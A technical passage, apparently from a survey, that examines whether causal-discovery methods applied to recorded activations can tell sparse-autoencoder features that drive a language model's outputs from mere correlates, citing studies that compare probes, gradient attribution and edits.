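where h is the residual stream at the current position, k is the residual stream at the earlier position and W is a fixed matrix. If h and k are sums of features, the score is a sum of products, each with one feature from h and one from k. The effect of either feature on the score is proportional to the value of the other.

Kamath and colleagues found an example of this in a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (large). Features for "small" activate features for "large" through a few attention heads, and features for "opposite" affect where those heads attend. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "petit" and its synonyms instead. The effect of a "small" feature on the logit for "grand" therefore seems to depend on whether the "opposite" features are active.

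The same thing can happen to D if another feature, S, acts as a gate:

L = D + D·S

S is −1 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of D. If S is 1, it doubles D's effect, and if S is −1, it cancels it. D is a true driver of the logit, since raising D from 0 to 1 raises L by 2 in half of all cases, or by 1 on average. But neither direction leaves an independent residual:

| Model | Value of the input | Possible residuals | Variance of residual |
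|---|---|---|---|
| D → L | D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D → L | D = −1 or 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| L → D | L = −2 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L → D | L = 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

With enough data, an analyst who tests the models D → L and L → D separately will reject both. An analyst who instead compares their HSIC scores and picks the direction with the lower one will wrongly conclude that the logit causes the feature. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 1/9 for D → L, the true direction, and 1/36 for L → D. The score for the true direction is also four times as high with a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between distinct data points, a common choice.

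An additive noise test can therefore accept an unused copy and reject a feature that drives the logit. A location-scale model, which allows the noise to grow with the cause, would not help here because it requires noise at every value of D, and there is none when D is 0. If D took the values 1, 2 or 3 instead, dividing the residual by D would leave S, which is independent of D, so the model would fit from D to L.

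### Features that are almost always zero

The gated example fails partly because D is sometimes zero, and SAE features are zero nearly all the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in several Gemma Scope SAEs with roughly 16,000 or 65,000 units, between 38 and 118 units were active on an average token. The average unit was therefore zero on about 99.5 per cent of tokens or more. Newer SAEs have similar proportions. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 series has a target of roughly 10 to 150 active units per token, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 units.

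Some units are active much more often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies "dense" units, meaning those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, though a dense unit can still be zero on most tokens.

A unit that is rarely active provides little usable data. In a recording of 10,000 tokens, a unit that is active on 0.2 per cent of them has only 20 non-zero values. The analyst has to estimate the curve relating the logit to the unit's activation from those 20 points and the average logit when the unit is at zero.

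The zeros also rule out one of the two models, the additive noise model from the logit to the feature. Let g(L) be the best prediction of the feature from the logit L. Whenever the feature is zero, the residual is exactly −g(L). If L varies continuously and g changes with it, these residuals change with L too, so the residual can't be independent of L, as the model requires. This is true whether or not anything in the network uses the feature.

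The model from the feature to the logit will probably fail too. Text could be about almost anything else when a unit for a rare topic is zero, but is probably about that topic when the unit is active, so the logit will often vary by a different amount in the two cases. The residual then depends on the feature, and testing each model separately would reject both.

An analyst can avoid the exact zeros by using the weighted sum φ·h, or the value an SAE unit has before its threshold sets small values to zero. But these values also include small contributions from other features with overlapping directions. These contributions add to the noise e, which affects the test's result in the unused-copy example.

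### Mixed sets of prompts

Analysts who want a lot of data usually combine many kinds of prompts, but a regression on the pooled data may mainly compare prompts with different answers and lengths. Guo and colleagues separated their prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens before comparing activations with outputs. When they pooled the prompts for a task, differences between these groups accounted for most of the typical regression coefficient.

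Suppose a feature and a logit are both higher on longer prompts but are unrelated among prompts of the same length. They will be correlated in data that pools prompts of different lengths. Prompt length has the same role as D in the unused-copy example, and the test's result again depends on how noisy the feature and the logit are.

Separating the prompts leaves very little data in each group. Guo and colleagues had 1,755 evaluation prompts, but no group had more than eleven, far too few for an additive noise test. Recording many tokens from each prompt does not solve this, because tokens from the same passage tend to have related activations and the consistency theorem requires independent data points. If a feature tracks the topic of a passage, 10,000 tokens from 100 passages contain little more information about it than 100 independent data points.

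### Where the assumptions could roughly hold

The assumptions are more plausible for a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues replace each MLP with a more interpretable approximation and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values on a given prompt. This makes features interact linearly on that prompt, so the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features. The weights can change from one prompt to the next, but if all the prompts follow one template and the attention patterns barely change, the weights may be nearly constant, and the rest of the network may act almost like additive noise.

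An observer who can choose the prompts can also make N more independent of X. In a template such as "When Anna and Paul went to the market", the observer could draw the names and the place separately at random. Features that track only the names would then be independent of features that track only the place. A feature near the end of the network would be the best candidate for the test, because fewer nonlinear steps separate it from the logit. But an exact copy of a name feature would still pass the test, even if the network never used the copy.

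A method that assumes additive noise can still work when the noise isn't additive. *Optimization-Free Topological Sort for Causal Discovery via the Schur Complement* (2026) tests such a method on simulated systems with 50 variables and 5,000 data points. With additive noise, the method's graphs differed from the true ones by an average of 3.6 arrows. When the size of the noise depended on the causes, the average fell to 0.4. But when the simulation cubed the sum of the causes' effect and the noise, the average rose to 94.4, and the method found only 3 per cent of the true arrows.

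These results suggest that multiplication alone does not make every method of this kind fail. They are weaker evidence that such methods would work on neural networks, because every variable in the simulations had its own independent noise, and activations have no such noise apart from rounding.

### Rejecting both models as a warning

If an analyst already knows that the logit can't cause the feature, the fit of the remaining model may still be informative. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, consider a target Y with some recorded causes X and some hidden causes H. If

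Y = f(X) + h(H), with X independent of H

then the residual is independent of X, and the regression correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed X. A dependent residual shows that this model is wrong. Either X is related to the hidden causes, or X's effect on Y depends on them, or both.

In the small network where both C and L are noisy, the residual depends on C because D is a hidden common cause. In the gated network, the residual depends on D because S changes D's effect. In both cases, the analyst is right not to treat the regression curve as the effect of an edit. But editing the feature changes the logit only in the gated network, and the analyst can't tell from the rejection alone which kind of network produced the data.

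Schultheiss and Bühlmann also check each recorded variable individually, by testing whether the residual is independent of it given all the others. If no variable passes, the analyst makes no causal claim, which they call "conservative but not wrong". This is more cautious than always naming a direction, and it could sometimes identify an effect that the overall test would miss. However, the other recorded variables must still account for any relationship between the feature and the hidden causes, which is hard to satisfy when about a hundred features are active at each position.

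Passing the test is weaker evidence in a transformer than it would be in most fields. Schultheiss and Bühlmann regard an independent residual as a useful sign that the regression describes a real effect, except in special cases such as jointly normal variables. An exact copy of a hidden cause is another special case. It would be rare in most fields, but exact or nearly exact copies are much more likely in a transformer, because it passes information from layer to layer by copying it.

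Gating, overlapping topics and zeros would probably make the test reject the model for almost every feature if an analyst used thousands of varied prompts. This warning would appear even for features with a large effect on the logit, so it wouldn't help the analyst decide which features to investigate. A rejection would be more informative in an experiment with a single template and randomly chosen words, where the analyst has some reason to expect the model to fit.

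## Telling a driving feature from a mere correlate

Unlike additive noise tests, some statistical methods allow for hidden common causes. Most of them can rule out some explanations of a correlation, but they give definite answers about a single feature only under assumptions that a neural network is unlikely to meet.

### Linear models with hidden causes

LiNGAM, the linear model with non-normal noise, has a version with hidden variables. *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (2024) writes each recorded variable as a weighted sum of its recorded causes, its hidden causes and its own noise. All the hidden causes and noise terms must be non-normal and independent of each other. For one feature X, one logit L and one hidden cause Z, a simple case is

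X = Z + N

L = bX + cZ + M

Here b is the effect of editing X, which is what the observer wants to know. Substituting for X gives

L = (b + c)Z + bN + M

Both recorded variables are therefore weighted sums of the independent sources Z, N and M. Independent component analysis can recover the weights if the sources aren't normally distributed, but it doesn't show which source is which. For each source that affects X, dividing its weight in L by its weight in X gives b + c for Z and b for N. Since the observer can't tell Z from N, both b and b + c are possible values for the effect of X.

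Each further hidden cause adds another candidate. According to *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, an early paper on this problem, the data no longer determine a unique model, but only finitely many models fit. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Salehkaleybar and Ghassami, 2019) gives an efficient way to find all the candidate effects.

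The observer only needs to know whether b is zero to tell a driver from a correlate. Salehkaleybar and Ghassami also propose a check for whether any causal path connects two recorded variables. It requires faithfulness, the assumption that no effects exactly cancel each other. In the example, if b is zero, N affects X but not L, so one of the two ratios is zero. Faithfulness rules out the only other explanation for a zero ratio, which is that N affects L by two routes that cancel.

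This would be very useful for studying a network, but it depends on N. The feature needs some variation of its own that can reach the logit only through the feature. An activation has no such variation apart from rounding, because the prompt determines it. Suppose that a feature adds up two earlier concepts and that nothing reads it:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ and L = Z₁ + 2Z₂ + M

The ratios are 1 and 2, so the analyst would conclude that X affects L with a strength of 1 or 2, when the true effect is zero. An exact but unused copy of a driving feature leads to the same error.

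Recording more variables can narrow down the candidates. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) works out exactly which causal graphs allow a unique answer for a given pair of variables. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) uses a proxy, a recorded variable that tracks the hidden cause. In a network, the proxy might be an earlier feature for the concept the analyst suspects is the hidden cause. *Bayesian estimation of possible causal direction in the presence of latent confounders* (2013) needs only two recorded variables and allows any number of hidden causes, but it estimates the causal direction, which the order of the layers already gives.

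Curved relationships sometimes help identify causal effects. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes a result for models in which hidden causes make normally distributed noise terms correlated. The causal effects in these models are generally identifiable if they grow more slowly than a straight line. With two variables, the correlated noise adds a straight line to the regression of L on X. Far from the centre, this line outgrows the real effect, so the analyst can measure it and subtract it. But the last step in a transformer is linear, apart from rescaling, so a feature near the end of the network may well have a straight-line effect on the logit. An analyst who assumed slower growth would mistake that effect for confounding.

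### Additive models with unrecorded variables

Maeda and Shimizu (2021), in *Discovery of Causal Additive Models in the Presence of Unobserved Variables*, allow every relationship to be curved. In their model, CAM-UV, each variable is a sum of separate functions of its direct causes, plus independent noise. Some of the causes may be unrecorded. The method regresses X and L on various sets of other recorded variables and tests whether the two residuals are independent of each other. With error-free tests, there are three possible results:

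- **No direct effect.** The residuals are independent for some choice of predictors that leaves out both X and L.
- **X directly affects L.** The residuals can be independent, but only if X is one of the predictors of L.
- **Undetermined.** No choice of predictors makes the residuals independent.

CAM-UV returns the undetermined result in two situations. In the first, X affects L through an unrecorded variable that directly affects L. In the second, X and L share a common cause that either is an unrecorded direct cause of both or affects them through unrecorded direct causes. When only a feature and a logit are recorded, a feature that drives the logit through later nonlinear layers is in the first situation, and a feature that merely shares a hidden cause with the logit is in the second, so CAM-UV cannot tell them apart.

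The difficulty arises when X affects L through an unrecorded variable and that variable's effect on L is nonlinear. No regression on X then removes all of X's influence from L, as in the work of Meier and colleagues on unrecorded mediators. Recording a common cause of X and L doesn't always help either. In a linear model, recording one variable on every path that connects X and L through a common cause is enough. But in CAM-UV, the pair stays undetermined if the last variable before X and the last variable before L on such a path are both unrecorded, even if the common cause is in the data.

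Maeda and Shimizu present the undetermined result as a way to avoid wrong conclusions, and it is better than guessing the direction. Later work has reduced the number of undetermined pairs. The method in *Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Causal Paths and Backdoor Paths* (2025) can show that some of these pairs have no direct link, though how far this can go is an open problem. *Use of Prior Knowledge to Discover Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Variables* (2024) adds prior knowledge to the search, which for a network could be the order of the layers. But that order is consistent with both a hidden path from X to L and a hidden common cause.

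### A test for confounding in a whole vector

In *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) consider an analyst who already knows the direction. They ask how much of the relationship between X and Y is due to the influence of X and how much to a hidden common cause. Their X is a vector of d variables, which could be the residual stream at one token position, and Y could be a logit:

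X = bZ + E

Y = a·X + cZ + F

The vector a contains the effect of each variable in X on Y. Z is a single hidden cause with variance 1, and E and F are independent noise. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives the coefficients

â = a + cΣ⁻¹b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The term cΣ⁻¹b is the error due to confounding, but the observer sees only the sum.

The method estimates the size of this error by comparing â with the principal components of X, which are the directions in which X varies most, next most and so on. If the effects in a are unrelated to how X varies, the squared length of a should be spread about evenly over the components. Confounding makes the spread of â less even. Suppose that X has 768 entries and no effect on Y, and that the noise E varies equally in every direction. Z adds variance along b, which makes b the first principal component, and â points exactly along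 it. That component then contains all of the squared length of â, compared with 0.13 per cent under an even spread.

The algorithm looks for the mixture of an even pattern and a confounded pattern that best matches the data. It returns the confounding strength

β = ‖cΣ⁻¹b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖cΣ⁻¹b‖²)

which is 0 if there is no confounding and 1 if X has no effect on Y.

A β near 0 or 1 would be informative about a single feature. If β is 0, the feature's regression coefficient is its effect, and if β is 1, no feature in the vector drives the logit. In between, β doesn't show which coefficients are wrong. The method also assumes linear effects, a single hidden cause and a large d. Its most doubtful assumption for a network is that a is unrelated to how X varies, because training adjusts the later layers to the activations the earlier layers produce. If the later layers mostly use directions in which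 the activations vary a lot, the method could report confounding where there is none.

### Recording a whole layer

An observer who records enough of the network doesn't have to worry about hidden common causes. Let H be the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position. The later layers compute the logit from H alone, so

L = F(H)

where F is a fixed function. Anything earlier in the network that affects the logit must do so through H, so no variable outside H can be a confounder. If someone adds an edit Δ to H, the new logit is F(H + Δ).

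The recording, H, has to include the full activations at every token position, because attention in the later layers uses earlier positions as well as the final one. Recording only the values of SAE units would leave out information, because an SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly and the later layers also use the part it misses. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, H contains 11,520 numbers.

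The network's design guarantees that the observer has measured every common cause, which an epidemiologist can rarely be sure of. The remaining task is to learn the function from H to the logits from many observed examples, and use it to predict the logit at H + Δ. If some prompts produce activations close to H + Δ, the observer can estimate that logit from theirs without editing any activations.

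Natural prompts may never produce the activations that an edit creates. Features for weapons and danger tend to rise and fall together, so raising one while holding the other fixed can create a state unlike any in the recording.

### Many networks fit the same recordings

Guo and colleagues prove that recordings generally don't determine an edit's effect, even if they contain all of H. Their Proposition 1 constructs other functions that fit the data equally well:

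1. Take the differences between all pairs of recorded activations, and let V be the set of all directions that combinations of these differences can produce.
2. Choose a vector ζ that is perpendicular to everything in V.
3. Pick one recorded activation x₁ and define a new function, F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁).

For every recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F′ gives the same logit as F. For an edit whose average over the prompts is ū, the effect changes by ζ·ū. If ū lies outside V, ζ can be chosen to give the effect any real value. This holds for both the first-order effect (the intervention attribution) and the full effect.

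A network with two features shows how this works. Suppose that both features are 0 on some prompts and 1 on all the others, so they are always equal. The logit equals the second feature, x₂. V contains only the direction in which both features change together, and a perpendicular vector is ζ = (t, −t). The alternative function is

F′(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ now stands for the first feature. Raising the first feature by one changes the logit by t. If t is 0, the first feature is an unused copy. If t is 1, it drives the logit and the second feature is the copy. If t is −5, raising the first feature lowers the logit by 5. The recordings are the same in every case.

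An additive noise test computes its residuals, HSIC scores and p-values from the recordings, so it must give the same result for all these networks. This is also true of correlations, tests for changing noise and classifiers trained on scatterplots. More prompts help only if their activations vary in new directions.

Guo and colleagues measured how much of a typical edit lies outside V. The median share of the edit's length outside V was at least 99.9 per cent in all four models they tested when they steered along a feature at the last token position, and 99.4 to 99.8 per cent when they ablated a feature. These figures are high partly because the groups of comparable prompts were small. Even the largest, with eleven prompts, can cover at most ten directions. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean natural text as a whole leaves most directions unexplored. In GPT-2 small, 769 prompts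 could in principle cover all 768 directions at one position.

But covering every direction is enough only if F is linear. A curved function can be zero at every recorded activation and steep in between, so adding it to F would also leave the data unchanged. An observer would need many activations close to the original state and in the direction of the edit.

Some further assumptions would make the effect identifiable:

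- **A linear response.** If F is linear and V contains the edit, a regression on all of H gives the correct effect.
- **Normally distributed activations.** If H is jointly normal and varies in every direction, the coefficients from a regression on all of H equal the average gradient of F, even if F is curved. SAE features are far from normal because they are usually zero.
- **No effect in unexplored directions.** This rules out the added term, but the recordings can't be used to test it.

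Limiting how sharply F can bend doesn't help, because the added term is a straight line. Assuming additive noise doesn't help either, because it restricts how X and L vary together in the recordings, and the recordings are the same for F and F′.

### Three ways a regression can mislead

To turn a correlation into a prediction about an edit, an analyst can fit a linear probe, which here means a straight line that predicts the output from the feature's recorded value. Multiplying the slope by the average change in the feature gives the probe-implied change, ρ. Guo and colleagues compare this with the intervention attribution, α, which uses the network's gradients. Their Theorem 1 splits the difference exactly:

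ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe measures how the output differs between prompts, while the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change on each prompt. For example, if F(x) = x³ and the recorded values of x are −1 and 1, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both.

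The omitted-variable term arises because features vary together. An edit changes only the feature, but when a feature is higher on one prompt than on another, many other activations differ too. The slope includes their effects, so an unused copy can get a large coefficient.

The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Ablation is the main case, since it removes a large value on some prompts and nothing on others. Let F(x) = x²/4, with recorded values 0 and 2 equally common. Ablation lowers x by 1 on average and the probe's slope is 1/2, so the probe-implied change is −1/2. The attribution is −1, because ablation changes x only on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it.

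In this last example, the probe's prediction is correct. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the real average effect is −1/2. The attribution is too large because it extrapolates the steep slope at x = 2 all the way to zero. Attribution is also an approximation, so a fair comparison has to check both predictions against real edits.

### Measurements on four models

Guo and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, adding numbers and working out who received a gift in a sentence. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

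They used 7,063 prompts to select features, mostly with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by their importance for predicting the output. They then used separate prompts to measure the effects of edits.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient predicted the sign of the ablation effect | Probe predicted the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
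| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe coefficient was therefore typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. The researchers simulated the results expected if the two quantities were equal, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one.

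The probe scored worse than random guessing on ablations, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe used only the feature's value at the last token position, so it predicted no change on any prompt where the feature was inactive there. When they instead averaged the feature over all positions, hardly any probes missed the edit completely. The predicted sign still differed from that of the attribution for 16 to 54 per cent of features, depending on the model and the type of average, and agreement was close to chance on the two Gemma models.

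Gradient attribution was most accurate for small edits. The researchers steered along 380 features with large probe coefficients, changing each by a quarter of its standard deviation. The attribution had the right sign every time and was almost exactly the right size, while the probe coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. A gradient should be accurate for changes this small, which altered the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a per cent. The larger edits are a harder test. When the researchers moved the features selected by FDFI by five times their maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its size for most of them.

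Correlations can mispredict the sizes of features' effects and also fail to identify the most influential feature. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which feature had the largest effect per unit of steering. FDFI ranked that feature first in 4 of the 28, compared with about 3 expected from random choice. Attribution ranked it first in all 28 for moderate edits and in 16 for edits as large as the feature's maximum activation.

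The results for sets of features were less one-sided. The researchers ablated up to ten features at a time on prompts they had not used to choose the attribution sets. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. A good statistical ranking may therefore find a group of features that matter together, even if it rarely finds the most influential one.

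None of these experiments used an additive noise test. Proposition 1 applies to such a test, but it shows only that recordings can't guarantee a correct answer. No one has measured how often an additive noise test would pick out influential features in practice.

### Other comparisons of correlation and intervention

Researchers had already found features with a clear meaning and no visible effect in much smaller networks. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. They fixed this feature at zero, at its maximum and at minus its maximum. In the examples they give, the model still produced the right number of expressions every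 time, up to eight. A feature for adjectives in a simple version of English also had essentially no effect on the sentences the model wrote. These experiments show that the model didn't need these features, but it may still have used the concepts, because other features may have carried the same information.

A feature's apparent meaning can be a reasonable guide to its effect, at least in the simple case of features that respond to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated such features at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers, this lowered the logit for the feature's word significantly more than ablating a comparable feature did. However, the researchers found these features by comparing SAE directions with the model's word vectors, which an observer with only recorded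 activations doesn't have.

The effects also varied with the type of word, the layer and the choice of SAE. Ablating a feature for a number or digit lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for a common noun. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was 13 to 30 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word stayed near its original rank, measured at the same layer, after 96 to 98 per cent of ablations, which suggests that other features carried the same information. Seeing a feature respond to one word therefore doesn't show that it has a large effect on the output.

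Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation for why a direction that detects a concept may fail to control it. They write the first-order effect of moving along a direction as a product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the movement changes the logits overall. Responsiveness is low if words for the concept have almost no chance of coming next, or are already almost certain. Alignment is how well the change in the logits favours those words over others. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Poor alignment could reverse the effect, so the same direction promoted a concept in one context and suppressed it in another.

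On any given prompt, only a few directions had high capacity. Their effective number was typically between 23 and 47, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and the directions changed with the prompt. Directions found by linear probes had only 38 per cent more capacity than random ones. Directions found by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept had 90 per cent more capacity than random ones.

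Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Steering with these probes worked 17 to 118 per cent better, depending on the model, while their accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3 per cent. Two directions can therefore detect a concept in recorded activations almost equally well and still differ greatly in how much they affect the output. They needed the network's gradients to find the more effective directions.

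## Published attempts to infer causal structure from activations

Several research groups have run causal-discovery methods on recorded activations and drawn arrows between features, although recordings can't guarantee a correct answer about the effect of an edit. Most of these arrows describe relationships in the photographs or texts that the network processed. A relationship in a photograph can run in the opposite direction from the corresponding one in the network, so such an arrow may give no information about what drives an output. In five studies published between 2017 and 2026, nobody edited a network to check an arrow.

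### Objects and features in photographs

Lopez-Paz and colleagues asked whether a large collection of still photographs contains statistical traces of causal relationships in the scenes. They used "cars cause wheels" to mean, roughly, that removing the cars from scenes would make wheels disappear more often than removing the wheels would make cars disappear. They looked for these traces with the neural causation coefficient (NCC), a classifier they had trained to classify scatterplots.

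They ran 99,309 photographs through an 18-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, and recorded 512 feature scores for each photograph. A second, smaller network used these features to score each photograph for 20 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and sofas. Pairing every feature with every kind of object gave 10,240 scatterplots, and the NCC estimated a causal direction for each.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues called a feature "causal" if the arrow ran from the feature to the object, and "anticausal" if it ran from the object to the feature. For cars, asphalt would be a causal feature, because cars tend to be where the roads are, while wheels and shadows would be anticausal. They adapted the terms from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), a paper on how causal direction affects machine learning.

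Nobody knew the true direction for these pairs, so the researchers checked the results indirectly. Many effects of an object are parts of it, as wheels are parts of a car, so the researchers predicted that anticausal features would depend more than causal ones on the object's own pixels. They blacked out a box around the object and recorded how much each feature's score changed. For all 20 kinds of object, the scores of the top 1 per cent of anticausal features (about five for each kind) changed more on average than those of the top 1 per cent of causal features. With the top 20 per cent, this was true for 16 kinds. Ranking the features by correlation produced no such pattern.

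Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at about one in a million. That calculation treats the 20 kinds of object as independent coin flips, but they share the same features and photographs, so the true figure is probably higher. The result is still good evidence that the NCC's answers are related to where in the picture a feature is active, but it is weaker evidence that the causal directions are right. Object features might have differently shaped distributions from background features, and in popular simulated benchmarks those shapes are enough to predict the answer.

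### Cars and wheels in the street and in the network

In the image network, all 10,240 pairs have the same possible direction. The object scores are calculated from the features, so a feature can affect an object score but an object score can't affect a feature. As a description of the computation, every "anticausal" arrow is therefore backwards:

| | In the street | In the network |
|---|---|---|
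| Take away the car | Its wheels go too | Setting the car score to zero leaves the wheel feature unchanged |
| Take away the wheels | The car is still there | Setting the wheel feature to zero may lower the car score |

Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that the scores come from running networks on pixels and so "are not related by a direct causal relationship". This is slightly too strong, since the object scores are computed from the features, but it is correct about the anticausal arrows. They treat each score as a proxy for something in the scene, and an apparent causal link between two scores as a hint about the scene.

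Lopez-Paz and colleagues also ran the NCC on pairs of object scores. The strongest results included "bus causes car" and "television causes sofa". These results can't describe the network's computation, because the 20 object scores are outputs of the same layer and none is an input to another. They are also doubtful as claims about scenes, because a living room is a likely common cause of televisions and sofas. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control over confounding or selection in the photographs.

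Errors in the feature scores can also reverse the inferred causal direction. Suppose the amount of wheel visible in a photograph equals the amount of car visible plus independent noise, because some wheels are hidden. If the network measures both amounts exactly, an additive noise model fits from car to wheel. Now suppose the two amounts always match and the wheel score is exact, but the car score has an independent error. The car score then equals the wheel score plus noise, so an additive noise model fits from wheel to car, even though cars are still the reason there are wheels in the picture.

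### Do representations keep the relations between labels?

Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, compared the causal relation between two attributes of an image with the relation between the activations that encode them. To ensure the first relation was known, they created it by choosing which images to use. One dataset consists of computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a room. To make floor colour "cause" wall colour, they set the probability of each wall colour for each floor colour, drew pairs of colours using these probabilities and selected pictures that matched. They did the same with photographs of faces, where the two attributes were whether the forehead was visible and whether the mouth was open.

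They then trained a separate predictor for each attribute and recorded its activations just before the final classification step. A new classifier called NCINet labeled the relation between the two sets of activations as X affects Y, Y affects X, or neither affects the other. NCINet's synthetic training data, unlike the NCC's, included pairs related only through a hidden common cause.

Wang and Boddeti first tested NCINet on simulated vectors of eight numbers, using types of function missing from its training data. NCINet was right 75.2 per cent of the time, the NCC 71.2 per cent, and an additive noise test 32.8 per cent. Guessing among three equally common answers would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The additive noise test was designed to choose between two directions, so Wang and Boddeti had to add a threshold below which its answer counted as "neither". This change may partly explain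 the test's poor result.

On the image data, they split the recordings into subsets and counted how often the inferred causal relation matched the one in the labels. The match was good in most cases on both datasets, and NCINet was more stable than NCC or RECI, which compares regression errors. The match improved as the predictors trained and got worse when they overfitted.

These arrows can't describe a computation either. The two sets of activations come from separate predictors that have only the image in common, so editing one set would leave the other unchanged.

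It is also debatable whether the relation between the labels is causal. Any mixture of pictures drawn from a table of wall colours given floor colours could also be drawn from a table of floor colours given wall colours. Wang and Boddeti say that their resampled data don't reflect the true causal relations between the attributes, and they used an entropy-based method to make sure that the labels had the intended direction. Their experiment therefore tests whether activations preserve a statistical asymmetry between two sets of labels. An accurate predictor should preserve it, because its activations contain nearly all the information in the label. This would also explain why the match depended on how well the predictors worked.

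Wang and Boddeti's results were less clear when they used the face photographs without resampling. The entropy method suggested that smiling has a weak effect on whether the eyes are visible. NCINet gave the same result for about 20 per cent of the subsets and found no causal relation for the rest. Wang and Boddeti describe this as the same trend, which seems to overstate the agreement, though they also say all the methods do badly when a relation is weak. They didn't edit any activations and considered it unclear how to intervene on an attribute such as gender inside a representation.

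### The parts of a story

Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) applied a test of residual independence to language models in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*. Their method, CREATOR, looks for unmeasured causal variables and assumes that the activations are weighted sums of them. It needs data from several sources in which the causal links are the same but their strengths differ.

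CREATOR extends DirectLiNGAM's search from recorded variables to directions in activation space. It looks for a direction that leaves independent residuals in every source, subtracts that direction's influence and repeats the search. A further step removes unnecessary arrows from the causal graph.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write news stories, fairy tales and plain texts, each with a background, a condition and an ending. They fed the stories to six language models and recorded the activations in the last layer. They used CREATOR to extract three variables from each model, then used keywords to match the variables to the three parts of the story. Based on common sense, they expected the background to affect the condition and the ending, and the condition to affect the ending.

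CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows, including all three in three of the six models. An earlier method, LiNGCReL, found 8. Ordering the variables at random and removing no arrows would get 9 right on average. CREATOR's result is therefore encouraging, although the three arrows for each model aren't independent and all six models were given the same kinds of stories.

CREATOR calculates all three variables from the same activation vector, so none is an input to another. An arrow from background to ending describes how stories work. Chen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest a better check for future work, which is to edit the variables and see whether the output changes as expected.

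### Features that follow one another in text

In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), Song, Sun and colleagues fitted a model with many more features and made stronger claims about the network. They say their arrows show how information flows through a language model as it generates text.

Let zₜ be the list of feature values at token t. Their model is

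zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ

The matrix B₁ contains the effects of features at the previous token, B₂ those of features two tokens back, and so on. M contains effects between features at the same token, and εₜ is noise. The activations are weighted sums of the features, as in an SAE. Training finds the features and the arrows together by minimising the error in reconstructing the activations, the size of the noise, and the number and strength of the arrows.

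Song and colleagues prove that this model is identifiable, apart from the order and scale of the features. The proof assumes that all effects are linear, the noise is independent across features and tokens, the same-token arrows contain no loops, and the connections are sparse. It also assumes that two features linked at the same token have different causes among the earlier tokens, and that the features have a smooth distribution with positive density everywhere.

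Some of these conditions are unlikely to hold for real activations. The researchers kept only the largest feature values at each token and set the rest to zero, so the distribution isn't smooth. The noise terms probably aren't independent either, because much of the new information at each position comes from one new token, which can affect many features at once. Penalising the size of the noise is a reasonable way to fit a model with independent noise, but a small penalty doesn't show that the noise is independent.

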